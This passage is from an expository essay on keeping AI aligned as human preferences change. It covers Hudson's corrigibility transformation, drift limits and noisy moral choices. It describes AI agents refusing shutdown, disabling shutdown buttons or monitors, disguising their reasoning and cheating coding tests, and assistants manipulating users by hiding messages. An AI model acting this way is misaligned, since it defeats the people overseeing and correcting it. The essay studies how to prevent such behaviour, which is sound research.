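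It also plans badly for the period after the change. Suppose the village's AI can repair a wall now for 5 points, or wait until its goal has changed and repair it better for 8. It waits, and then may never repair the wall, because its new goal may not value the repair. More generally, as Armstrong admits, it will sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain under its present goal.

This limits how far indifference protects people from influence. The AI has no reason to reshape the children's wishes to keep the orchard, but it also has no reason not to, and the proof assumes that reshaping them leaves $u$ unchanged. If children who love orchards would weed the plot unpaid, and this is worth even a tenth of a point by today's wishes, the AI will raise them to love orchards. The proof does not cover preferences that affect the world through people's behaviour, and neither does the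 privacy assumption.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite its default incentives to resist. Indifference is weaker than cooperation. Armstrong notes that an indifferent AI might dismantle its own off switch for the raw materials, or build other agents that nobody can update. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson's less technical account of the corrigibility transformation, adds that indifference gives the agent a strong incentive to manipulate its own beliefs. In Armstrong's formula, for instance, the compensation depends on how well the agent expects its old goal would have gone, so the agent gets more compensation if it makes that expectation more optimistic.

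### Aiming at the limit of a sequence of goals

Skalse and Shovelain want an AI that looks for a better understanding of its goal and doesn't merely tolerate one. They suggest defining a process that produces a sequence of goals, $U_1, U_2, U_3, \dots$, and telling the AI to maximise the limit:

$$U_\infty = \lim_{i \to \infty} U_i$$

In their example, each round runs detailed computer emulations of several human brains for many subjective years. The emulated people can talk to each other and consult a copy of the internet. At the end, they write down their best guess at what humans want, with notes for the next round. Nobody has to run this process, because it only defines the goal. The AI has to work out where the sequence of rounds leads by whatever means it can.

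Suppose the successive guesses at how much the village values its orchard are 10, 6, 8, 7, 7.5 and so on, with each correction half the size of the last and in the opposite direction. The limit is 7⅓. An AI that recognizes the pattern can use that number immediately. While it is unsure of the limit, it should prefer actions that are good under most of the plausible limits, and keep its options open. It has a reason to learn more about $U_\infty$, but not by methods that are bad under $U_\infty$, such as unethical experiments.

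If the process is pure calculation, the AI cannot change its result, just as it cannot change the digits of π. This removes the motive to shape the goal more completely than indifference does, though the AI may still want to influence people whose help it needs. But the definition of the process must then contain everything relevant about human values from the start. Skalse and Shovelain consider letting the process request new information, such as a survey. The AI could probably influence the answers, and the limit of the process might depend on when the survey was taken. They find it very hard to see how the AI would then keep the intended incentives. Any system that collects new information from living people faces the same difficulty.

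The AI would still have a motive to block changes to its goal, because Skalse and Shovelain intend it to resist any change that would stop it from aiming at $U_\infty$. This resistance is right if the process leads to a good limit. But if the designers chose a bad process and noticed later, the AI would have a reason to stop them from replacing that process. In this respect, the proposal is a more careful version of Dai's frozen goal that permanently fixes a procedure instead of a date. Today's children would get their football pitch only if the emulated people would conclude that they should.

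A commenter on *Updating Utility Functions* objected that the hardest part of the problem is hidden inside the process, and that an AI without a rough idea of where the sequence is heading might be too uncertain to do anything useful. The objection seems right. Skalse and Shovelain describe their process only as an illustration and don't argue that its limit exists.

### Letting the agent refuse updates

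Hudson's corrigibility transformation, from a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, rewards each action with $Q(s, a, \text{refuse})$, the action's expected value under the original goal if the agent refuses updates, plus a bonus $\delta$ if the agent accepts them. The agent can freely refuse only updates that arrive through a designated channel, such as an official shutdown button. The algorithm also sets the agent's discount factor to zero, so that the agent maximizes only this immediate reward, and gives the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out.

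Hudson illustrates the method with a robot that must cross a tile to reach a target. Crossing the tile may trigger a request to shut down, and a button off the direct route disables such requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is worth 10, the detour to the button subtracts 2, the request arrives half the time, and the bonus is 1.

| Action | Value by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
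|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | **10** | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 5 | **10 + 1 = 11** |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8 + 1 = 9 |

With its original goal, the robot ignores the shutdown request. If its designers forbade it to refuse, it would press the button, because 8 is more than 5. If they gave it 20 points for every shutdown it accepted, it would walk back and forth over the tile until a request came. After the transformation, it goes straight to the target and shuts down if anyone asks. It has no reason to provoke a request, because it gets its bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

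The proofs cover *basic* goals, which place no value on what the agent's goal is. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates through designated channels could never take effect. Every transformed basic goal meets this definition, and until the first update request it performs as well as the original. Hudson also shows that no other corrigible goal can do better by the original goal's standard. This follows almost directly from the construction, because the transformed agent takes the actions that would be best if its goal were certain to last, and any corrigible agent must act as though its goal were certain to last. The performance results also depend on the privacy-like condition from the previous section.

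The transformation deals well with Dai's original problem. Suppose the effort of rewriting its code would lower the village AI's score by 1 point. The AI already scores the orchard at 20, as if it were going to refuse all updates, so rewriting would leave it with 19. It therefore leaves its code alone, accepts the children's reading when it comes, and builds the pitch. The 1-point loss matters because, as Hudson points out, the method doesn't discourage blocking updates in ways that take no effort.

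An AI could also get round the repair by building a second AI with a frozen goal. Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse updates to any agents it creates, again without penalty, but penalises it for creating agents that are not corrigible. Designers would need to know which actions create such agents, but nobody has fully defined what counts as creating one.

### Tests on grids and language models

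Hudson trained small neural networks on a version of the shutdown task with two tiles, each of which shuts the agent down 90% of the time. One tile represents a designated channel and the other an unauthorised one, and each has a button that disables it. The agent should disable the unauthorised tile and accept shutdown from the designated one. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times.

| Type of agent | Accepted shutdown with both tiles active | Accepted shutdown with only the designated tile active |
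|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 92% |
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 8% |
| Small extra reward for shutting down | 6% | 8% |
| Large extra reward for shutting down | 9% | 9% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 2% |

Since the tile sends a request only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly all the requests. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly disabled the designated tile, doing so in 80% of runs when it was the only one active. The comparison with the large extra reward is weaker evidence. That reward was four times the reward for reaching the target, so a well-trained agent would have sought to be shut down. These agents usually refused and walked on, which suggests they hadn't finished learning.

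In another grid, agents gathered ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted an update in 95–98% of episodes, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents refused in about 95%. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid being caught. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 fruits under supervision, compared with nearly 8 for ordinary agents. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates did so in 96% of episodes where fruit was plentiful, almost as often as transformed agents, but in only 74% where it was scarce.

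Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, without training them. The models had to write code for tasks that they could pass only by cheating the tests. They were told that another model would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt gave them a way to disable this monitor, they used it 73% of the time on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, this fell to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%, and Kimi-K2.5 accounted for almost all of this drop. The models still cheated in about 92% of tasks, as the original goal required.

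These numbers are striking, but they are weak evidence about incentives because the models may simply have done as they were told. The ordinary prompt told them to pass the tests without getting caught. The other told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but "without actually disabling the monitor". Training a model on the transformed reward would be a better test, and Hudson suggests it as a next step.

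### What the update will say

The transformation removes one motive for shaping people's preferences. The village's AI scores every action as if it could refuse a reading of the children's preferences. It therefore scores the orchard at 20 whether or not the children come to love it, and gains nothing by bringing them up to do so.

The motive remains when the AI needs people's help. Maya's assistant, in the previous section, scored her vegetable garden at 6 if it left her alone and at 9 if it hid her neighbours' messages about parking spaces, because she might otherwise stop watering. Refusing updates would keep the assistant working on the garden but wouldn't keep Maya watering it. The transformed assistant therefore still prefers to hide the messages, which gives it a reward of $9 + \delta$ rather than $6 + \delta$. It counts as corrigible by Hudson's definition because it would also hide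 them if no update could ever change its goal. It then accepts the next reading of Maya's preferences, which is more likely to show that she wants vegetables because the assistant hid the messages.

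## The consumer whose tastes follow consumption: improvement, cycles and drift

Maya's assistant changed her by hiding messages, and the video service changed Bob by showing him conspiracy theories. A system can also change people just by giving them what they want, because people get used to what they have. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has studied this effect since 1971. Economists usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, and most have assumed that those preferences are fixed. They do so, von Weizsäcker explains in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), because judging an economy by preferences it has shaped is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He proposes the one-step rule, which compares each new situation only with the one just before it, by the tastes that the earlier situation produced.

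### Improvement sequences

In the simplest version of the theory, a person consumes one *basket* of goods in each period, and their tastes depend only on the basket from the period before. Write $y \succ_x z$ if someone who is used to basket $x$ prefers $y$ to $z$. An *improvement sequence* is a finite list of baskets $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$ in which

$$x_{t+1} \succ_{x_t} x_t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T-1$$

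In an improvement sequence, each basket is better than the last, judged by the tastes that the last one induced. If a person's tastes follow their consumption, an assistant that satisfies their preferences as they stood one step earlier follows an improvement sequence whenever it changes what they consume.

The following example simplifies one of von Weizsäcker's and uses invented numbers. Nadia reads books and watches films. When she is used to $a$ books and $b$ films a month, she gives a basket of $p$ books and $q$ films the penalty

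$$\frac{a}{p} + \frac{b}{q}$$

and prefers whichever basket has the lower penalty. Her present basket always has a penalty of 2.

| Basket | Penalty when used to 6 books, 2 films | When used to 4 books, 5 films | When used to 3 books, 8 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 books, 2 films | 2 | 3.17 | 4.5 |
| 4 books, 5 films | **1.9** | 2 | 2.35 |
| 3 books, 8 films | 2.25 | **1.96** | 2 |

Nadia starts with 6 books and 2 films. If her assistant offered her 3 books and 8 films straight away, she would refuse. But she accepts 4 books and 5 films, and once she is used to those, she accepts 3 and 8, by which time she thinks her old basket is terrible.

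At the start she prefers the first basket to the last, but by the end her preference has reversed. Von Weizsäcker resolves this conflict by asking which basket she can reach from the other through improvements alone. She can get from the first to the last in two improvements, but no sequence of improvements leads back.

### Going round in circles

Von Weizsäcker also describes a person unlike Nadia, for whom living with A makes B the favourite, living with B makes C the favourite, and living with C makes A the favourite. The scores below are invented.

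| Living with | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | **10** | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | **10** |
| C | **10** | 0 | 5 |

Every move in the sequence A, B, C, A is an improvement. Suppose that each move costs 1. The person still gains 4 by moving, according to their tastes at the time, so they keep going. After 30 moves they have completed the cycle ten times and are back at A, having paid 30. The assistant has recorded 30 improvements worth 120 in total.

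All three designs keep moving the person. The one-step design always moves to the current favourite. The re-reading planner plans each move as the last, then reads the new preferences and moves again. The summed design plans to keep the person moving, because each move has a net score of 9 and staying put scores only 5. Over 30 steps, cycling scores 270 and leaving the person at A scores 150.

Some people could cycle between just two options. In another of von Weizsäcker's examples, a man sells his piano for €500, finds that he now values a piano at more than €700, and buys a similar one for €700. He has a piano again but is €200 poorer. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences *anti-adaptive* and argues that they would be rare. Traders would make a living from people who had them, the victims would eventually learn, and evolution would have selected against such preferences in harsher times.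 He also points to experiments on the *endowment effect*, in which people value a coffee mug more once they own it, the opposite of what happens with the piano.

### When improvements cannot circle

Preferences are *adaptive*, in von Weizsäcker's sense, if getting used to something never counts against it:

$$\text{if } y \succ_x x, \text{ then } y \succ_y x$$

The same must hold for "at least as good as". Someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences are a special case of the definition. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) relates the idea to what the philosopher Jon Elster called "sour grapes", the habit of thinking less of things one cannot have.

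Adaptive preferences rule out the piano seller's mistake, since someone who has moved from $x$ to $y$ will not want to go straight back. Longer cycles are still possible. The person who moves from A to B to C and then back to A has adaptive preferences, because after each move they prefer the new option to the one they have just left.

Von Weizsäcker therefore needs further conditions:

- *Continuity*: a small enough change in the baskets or in the person's tastes does not reverse a preference.
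- *Non-satiation*: people always prefer a basket with more of every good.
- *Regularity*: take any basket and draw the curve of other baskets that the person finds equally good. If a change of tastes gives a different curve through the same basket, the two curves meet only there.

With two goods, adaptive preferences that meet these conditions never allow an improvement sequence to return to its start (Theorem 1). With more goods, von Weizsäcker adds the condition that if improvements lead from $x$ to $z$ through $y$, some blend of $x$ and $z$ must also work as the intermediate step. The theorem does not apply to the cycle through A, B and C, because these are separate options with nothing in between.

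The full proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for cases in which scores are comparable across tastes. Let $U(x; z)$ be the score that someone used to $z$ gives to $x$, and assume that each basket gets its highest score from people who are used to it. Then along any improvement sequence

$$U(x_0; x_0) < U(x_1; x_0) \le U(x_1; x_1) < U(x_2; x_1) \le U(x_2; x_2) < \dots$$

The strict inequalities are the improvements, and the others come from getting used to each new basket. The score rises along the sequence, so the sequence can't end where it began. The assumption fails in the example with A, B and C, because someone used to A gives B a score of 10, while someone used to B gives it only 5. When scores aren't comparable, the proof for many goods repeatedly replaces intermediate baskets with blends of their neighbours. This flattens the sequence until it lies in a plane, where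 the result for two goods applies.

### A fixed ranking behind changing tastes

Something in Nadia's case rises with every improvement, namely the number of books multiplied by the number of films. It goes from 12 to 20 to 24. This is no accident. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so a penalty below 2 requires

$$\frac{a}{p} \times \frac{b}{q} < 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad pq > ab$$

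Nadia's tastes keep changing, but the product ranks baskets in the same way whatever she is used to.

Theorem 2 says that such a ranking exists much more generally. Assume continuity and non-satiation, and suppose that improvement sequences never circle. Suppose also that what a person ends up buying on a given budget does not depend on the tastes they started with. Then there is a fixed function $V$ such that

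$$V(y) > V(x) \iff \text{an improvement sequence leads from } x \text{ to } y$$

The person's preferences are therefore adaptive. If the person moved from $x$ to $y$ and then wanted to go back, they could cycle between the two.

The proof is based on what people buy in the long run. Von Weizsäcker shows that if a person on a steady budget settles on $y$ when they could have afforded $x$, then improvements lead from $x$ to $y$. If the person starts at $x$ with a budget slightly too small for $y$, every change they make is an improvement by their tastes at the time, and these changes bring them close to $y$. A small rise in the budget then takes them to $y$. If long-run choices went in a circle, improvements would too, and the theorem assumes there are no circular improvements. By a standard result in economics, choices free of such circles fit a single fixed ranking, which here is $V$.

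In 1971, von Weizsäcker proved a version for two goods and conjectured that it would extend to any number. Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (1976) gives a counterexample. In the family of habits that Pollak studied, a long-run ranking exists only if the demand it describes could come from people whose satisfaction from each good does not depend on how much they have of the others. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, cite a similar result by Ahmad El-Safty and conclude that this model of habits has very limited relevance to judgements about welfare.

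Von Weizsäcker's later theorems cover any number of goods by adding assumptions. The 2005 version assumes that improvements never circle and calls this assumption "adaptive preferences". The 2013 version derives the absence of circles from the definition above and the condition about detours. Pollak's counterexample still matters because, if the other assumptions of Theorem 2 hold and there is no long-run ranking, improvements must be able to circle.

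The theorems also concern goods that people can have in any amount. In 2005 von Weizsäcker noted that the result does not simply carry over to goods that come only in whole units. Many choices an assistant might help with, such as a career, a religion or a city, are more like A, B and C than like flour, so its designers can't count on the theorem to prevent circles. To catch some of them, the assistant can check whether it is about to return someone to an option they recently paid to leave, and if so, tell them and ask what has changed.

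### Is the end of the sequence better?

$V$ shows which baskets people can reach by improvements. Treating it as a measure of welfare requires a reason to think that such sequences are good for people, and von Weizsäcker's reason is the *Improvement Axiom*. Under this axiom, people offered either an improvement sequence or an unchanging life with its first basket choose the sequence, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. They must also expect that the sequence won't lead them back to where they started. He considers this a rather weak assumption, and it is the only place where his theory compares living with one set of tastes to living with another.

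Pollak's reply, which Albert and Hahnel quote, describes a nonsmoker who would rather smoke half a pack of cigarettes a day than none, but would rather smoke none than three packs. Once used to half a pack, he moves up to a pack, then to three. Every step is an improvement, so $V$ ranks three packs above none. Pollak thinks the man's willingness to reach three packs by small steps, when he would refuse a single large one, shows only that he does not understand how habits form.

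Albert and Hahnel agree about the smoker but blame the model's assumption that people never consider how a choice will affect their tastes. People sometimes do, as when they take piano lessons partly to enjoy music more. Pollak had considered judging a change by whether someone would still make it if they took full account of its effect on their later tastes. He was reluctant to use this test because his theory of consumer demand assumes that people ignore that effect. This seems a poor reason to reject it as a standard of welfare, since shortsighted people can still be better off with what they would have chosen with foresight. An assistant could supply some of that foresight by telling a nonsmoker, before ordering his first half-pack, how smoking that much tends to change people's tastes.

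Von Weizsäcker's article *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* argues that human behaviour and institutions are stable because preferences are adaptive, and that anti-adaptive preferences would make them unpredictable. In a comment on the article, *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Christoph Vanberg also points out that these are not the only two possibilities, so evidence against one doesn't establish the other. Von Weizsäcker defends the hypothesis in his book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), arguing that a large body of research on the limits of human rationality is consistent with it. That consistency doesn't show that preferences always change in this way.

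Vanberg also finds the Improvement Axiom plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less plausible for alcohol or tobacco. The axiom introduces a new kind of preference, because people in the theory had until then compared only baskets, and now they must compare whole sequences of them. If they can do that, it isn't clear why an economist should still rank the baskets.

Vanberg's most serious worry is how $V$ might be used. If $V$ ranks $z$ above $x$, and a person at $x$ refuses to jump to $z$, a policy maker could decide that the person is mistaken and force the jump, as parents force children to practise the piano. Von Weizsäcker does not recommend this, and defines liberty partly by the idea that a choice is legitimate simply because it is the person's own. But he does welcome entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have rejected beforehand and come to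 appreciate afterwards. An AI that maximised $V$ could follow the policy maker's reasoning and move Nadia straight to 3 books and 8 films against her will, whereas the one-step rule at least requires her agreement at each step.

### Gandhi and the pills

The smoker's preference changes never form a cycle, but they are an example of *drift*, a long series of small changes whose total the person would have rejected at the start. Ruling out cycles does not prevent drift, because preferences can move far from where they began without returning to an earlier point.

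Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) gives a purer example. Gandhi refuses a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, even for $1 million. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts. The person then repeats the offer.

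After careful thought, the original Gandhi might take five pills, which would leave him with 95% of his reluctance and $5 million. But the decision about the sixth pill falls to a Gandhi who cares slightly less about pacifism and finds 90% acceptable. If each Gandhi will tolerate losing a further 5%, they continue until none of the reluctance is left. At $1 million per percentage point, the last Gandhi has $100 million and goes on a violent rampage through Delhi.

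Each pill is an improvement by the tastes Gandhi has after taking the previous one. If no Gandhi ever wants to undo a pill, there are no cycles, and $V$ ranks the Gandhis by how many pills they have taken. An assistant with the one-step design would give him each pill as he asked for it. A re-reading planner would plan to stop after five, but its stopping point would move one pill further away each time it read his preferences. A planner that foresaw this, like the foreseeing agent on the grid, might refuse the first pill. Alexander finds that answer odd too, because refusing means giving up a million dollars to avoid becoming someone almost indistinguishable from the original Gandhi.

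Alexander's remedy is a limit fixed in advance. The original Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a *Schelling fence*, after the Schelling point, which here means an arbitrary point that becomes special as a dividing line. A fence works best if it stands out. Someone playing a computer game late at night can decide to stop at midnight, but a decision to stop at 12:10 is hard to keep, because 12:20 looks just as good.

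An assistant could enforce the fence by judging the number of pills by Gandhi's first reading and everything else by his latest. This puts a small piece of static alignment inside a dynamic system, with the usual drawback that the assistant has to refuse Gandhi when, after five pills, he asks it to move the fence. The version with the friend is gentler because it penalizes the sixth pill without making it impossible. Either way, Gandhi has to foresee, before he takes the first pill, that each one will make him more willing to take the next. That is easy with numbered pills, but much harder for Nadia, who never decided to give up half her books.

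### Limits on each step and on the total

The cap and budget that Kanwal and Tran propose, mentioned in Bob's case, do not require anyone to foresee a particular slope. Their formulas compare the person's expected preferences at time $t$ under the AI's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. The two limits are

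$$\Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B$$

Kanwal and Tran call $\delta_{\max}$ a limit on a single step. If it limits only how far preferences move from one step to the next, it can't prevent drift. Suppose opinions run from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), and $\delta_{\max}$ is 0.01. An assistant can then move someone from one end to the other, a distance of 2, in 200 permitted steps.

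The formula, however, limits the gap between the person and the baseline. Taken literally, it stops drift, since a second step of 0.01 in the same direction would make the gap 0.02. But it also rules out every lasting change larger than 0.01, however slow it is and however much the person wants it.

There is a similar question about what to count in the total. The table compares four ways of counting for a person whose tastes would not have changed under the baseline.

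| What the limit counts | 200 steps of 0.01 in one direction | One lasting change of 0.5 at the first step | 0.01 forward and 0.01 back, 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single step | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Sum of all steps | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Largest gap from the baseline | 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Sum of the gaps over 200 steps | 201 | 100 | 1 |

The budget $B$ in the formula applies to the last row, and it penalizes even changes that the person welcomes. Suppose a man asks his assistant to help him enjoy vegetables, and it succeeds at once, with a lasting shift of 0.5. The gap stays at 0.5, so that amount is deducted from the budget at every step, and a budget of 2 runs out after four steps. To stay within the budget, the assistant would have to persuade him to stop liking vegetables, or never help him at all.

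Adding up the steps counts the man's change in tastes only once and leaves 1.5 for other changes. But it also counts swings that cancel out, including random variation in people's answers. A limit on the largest gap avoids both problems. It ignores small swings, lets the man keep his new tastes, and stops a long drift once the gap reaches the limit. It is also the closest of the four to Gandhi's oath. Kanwal and Tran's per-step formula already has this form, but would work better with a larger $\delta_{\max}$ than its description as a single-step limit suggests.

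Renewing the budget every year would keep people from running out, but it would then work like a cap on each step, with each step lasting a year, and drift could continue at the permitted rate for life. If the budget never renews, someone who has used it up on good changes can't get help with another.

None of these limits separates good changes from bad ones. A limit that would stop Gandhi halfway would also stop a heroin user halfway to recovery. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path already involves harm such as addiction. They also propose testing whether the person, judging by their final preferences, endorses what happened. Many recovered addicts would pass this test, but so would the last Gandhi, who has no objection to what he has become. Asking people at the start which changes they want would distinguish the two cases,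 because the heroin user could exempt recovery from the limit and the original Gandhi would not exempt murder. This helps only with changes people can describe beforehand, and would not cover a taste for something they have never tried.

### Measuring a shift in preferences

Any such limit requires measuring how far someone's preferences have moved. Kanwal and Tran list several measures but don't choose one, because the choice depends on how the system represents preferences. If the system stores them as a list of numbers, it can use ordinary geometric distance. If it stores the probabilities of different choices, it can use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how easily one could tell two sets of probabilities apart, or the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one set into the other.

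These measures can compare the same changes differently. Suppose someone who always ordered salad now orders another dish a fifth of the time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same whether the new dish is soup or a burger. The Wasserstein distance is larger for the burger if the designer has specified that burgers are further from salad than soup is.

The choice of measure can also allow slow drift. Suppose someone's chance of ordering salad falls from 80% to 60%, with burgers making up the rest. If this happens all at once, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.024. If it happens in twenty steps of one percentage point, the divergences add up to only about 0.0012, because for small changes the divergence shrinks with the square of the step. A budget that added them up would therefore count a slow drift as about a twentieth of a sudden change of the same size. Taking the square root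 of each divergence before adding makes the two totals nearly the same.

The averages in Kanwal and Tran's formula can also hide a shift. An assistant might be equally likely to turn a moderate voter into a committed supporter of either party. On the scale from −1 to 1, the expected result is 0, where the voter started, so the formula records no shift. It would be safer to compare the whole range of possible outcomes, or to measure the distance for each outcome and then take the average.

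A system cannot observe preferences directly, so Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would do in some fixed situation. The result depends heavily on which situation is chosen. In ordinary life a Gandhi with 70% of his reluctance may behave like the original, and a test built from ordinary situations would show no change until it was too late. The test would have to include hard cases, in which a small loss of reluctance changes his behavior.

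Asking about preferences can change them. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and that their preferences depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. An assistant that changed its questions over the years could mistake the effect of the wording for drift. Asking the same questions each time avoids this, though people may repeat answers they remember.

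Even after designers have chosen a baseline, nobody can observe how the same person would have turned out under it. A company can, however, estimate the difference across many users by experiment. Kanwal and Tran describe a study before the 2018 US election in which researchers randomly assigned some people to deactivate Facebook. Those people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. An AI company could similarly give some users a version that does not adapt to them, then ask both groups the same questions a year later. Small daily shifts that no test could detect in one person might then show up in the average. The experiment would not show which users had changed. The average could also hide changes in opposite directions, so the company would need to compare the spread of answers in each group as well.

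## Moral choices that differ between sessions: noise and the latest reading

People whose preferences haven't changed may still answer the same question differently on Monday and Wednesday. An assistant that acts on their latest answer will then treat the inconsistency as a change of mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people's answers vary when they are asked which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

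### The same choice on different days

Keswani and colleagues invited members of the public to five online sessions, about two days apart on average. In each session, a participant compared 60 pairs of imaginary patients. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add, how long they had waited, and how many violent crimes they had committed. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and the results cover only them. Only 132 completed all five.

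For each repeated pair, a person's usual answer is the patient they chose more often. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Someone who tossed a coin would depart from their usual answer about 34–38% of the time over six to ten showings, rather than 50%, because the usual answer is whichever one happened to come up more often. So on the hardest pairs, people departed from their usual answer more than half as often as they would have by guessing.

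This measure doesn't separate noise from a lasting change of mind. Someone who chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times gets the same score as someone who alternates. The design could help separate noise from lasting change, since two different answers within one 22-minute session are probably noise. But the score pools answers from the same session with answers from different days.

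Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decide. For each person and session, they fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the person's choices from the eight facts. They measured how often a person's models from two sessions agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients, beyond chance. Agreement was lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). They don't report how many people's models changed. They label half the participants "model unstable" only because they split the participants at the median. They also split them at the median by the stability of their answers, which gives four groups.

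| Answers | Model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more on the fact that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but they began by weighing more facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They went on weighing many facts |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They went on weighing many facts, but changed how much each one counted |

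Inconsistent people were harder to predict. A neural network trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. The gap was only 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but that model made more errors in every group.

The researchers then trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. In the least stable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training, clearly for three of the four training sessions. But in the study's regression for networks trained on the first session, the least stable group's error was already about 10 points above the most stable group's at the first later question. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions since then adds only about 3 points. If drift were the main cause, the gap should start small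 and widen, so noise probably mattered more over these eight days or so. Part of the gap may also arise because a complicated way of deciding is harder to learn from 60 answers.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is more than random noise, because people were less consistent on pairs they found difficult and when they weighed many facts. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because noise alone would make close choices less stable. Suppose someone has fixed preferences but answers with some randomness. If they choose patient A 95% of the time, two of their answers will differ about 10% of the time. If the choice is closer and they choose A 60% of the time, two answers will differ 48% of the time.

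The researchers are more convincing when they argue that choices alone can't show why people change. Those who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired, or may have worked out what they cared about. In the first case an assistant should prefer their earlier answers, and in the second their later ones. They therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

### When the latest reading is the best guide

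A simple model shows when the latest reading is the best guide to a person's next preference. Suppose a preference is a number that moves randomly at each step, with variance $D$, and that each reading contains a separate random error with variance $N$. The latest reading misses the person's most recent movement and contains one error, so its average squared error is

$$D + N$$

The mean of the last $n$ readings has an average squared error of

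$$\frac{N}{n} + D\,\frac{(n+1)(2n+1)}{6n}$$

Averaging divides the noise by $n$ but uses older preferences. The mean misses all of the newest movement in preferences, $(n-1)/n$ of the movement before that, and so on down to $1/n$ of the oldest. The factor that multiplies $D$ is the sum of the squares of these fractions.

| Readings averaged | Noisy answers, slow change ($N=9$, $D=1$) | Clear answers, fast change ($N=1$, $D=9$) |
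|---|---|---|
| 1 (the latest) | 10 | **10** |
| 2 | 5.75 | 11.75 |
| 4 | about 4.1 | about 17.1 |
| 5 | **4** | 20 |
| 6 | about 4.03 | about 22.9 |

The latest reading beats the mean of $n$ readings when $N < (2n-1)D/6$. This condition is hardest to meet when $n$ is 2, so the latest reading beats every such mean only if $D$ is more than twice $N$. That requires preferences to move a lot between readings compared with the noise in people's answers.

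A running average can do slightly better than either. After each reading, the assistant updates its estimate to a weighted average of the old estimate and the new reading. In the noisy case, the best weight for the new reading is about 28%, which lowers the error to 3.5. In the fast-changing case, the best weight is about 91% and the error is 9.9, so an assistant that used only the latest reading would be almost as accurate.

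The assistant needs $N$ and $D$ to choose a weight. It can estimate them by asking the same question twice in one sitting and again later. The difference between two answers has variance $2N$ if they come from the same sitting and $2N + D$ if they come one step apart. The kidney study repeated its questions in this way, although its participants chose between two patients instead of giving a number.

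Suppose someone's view on a moral question is fixed, but 20% of their answers depart from it. Their latest answer matches that view 80% of the time, the majority of their last three answers about 90%, and the majority of their last five about 94%. But if they really change their mind, an assistant that follows the majority of the last five usually won't switch to the new view until they have answered three more times.

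The model assumes that preferences move a little at every step, but many real changes are rare and sudden. It also assumes that the errors are independent. If someone is tired all evening, their answers may all lean the same way, and averaging them won't remove the error. The model also doesn't address whether the next preference is the one the AI should serve, as discussed in the example of Alice's burger.

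It also assumes that the assistant doesn't influence the person, and averaging does little to prevent such influence. If Bob's video service used the mean of its last two readings, the second conspiracy video would score 0 instead of +100, and converting him would become worthwhile from the fourth step instead of the third.

### Assistants built to follow changing users

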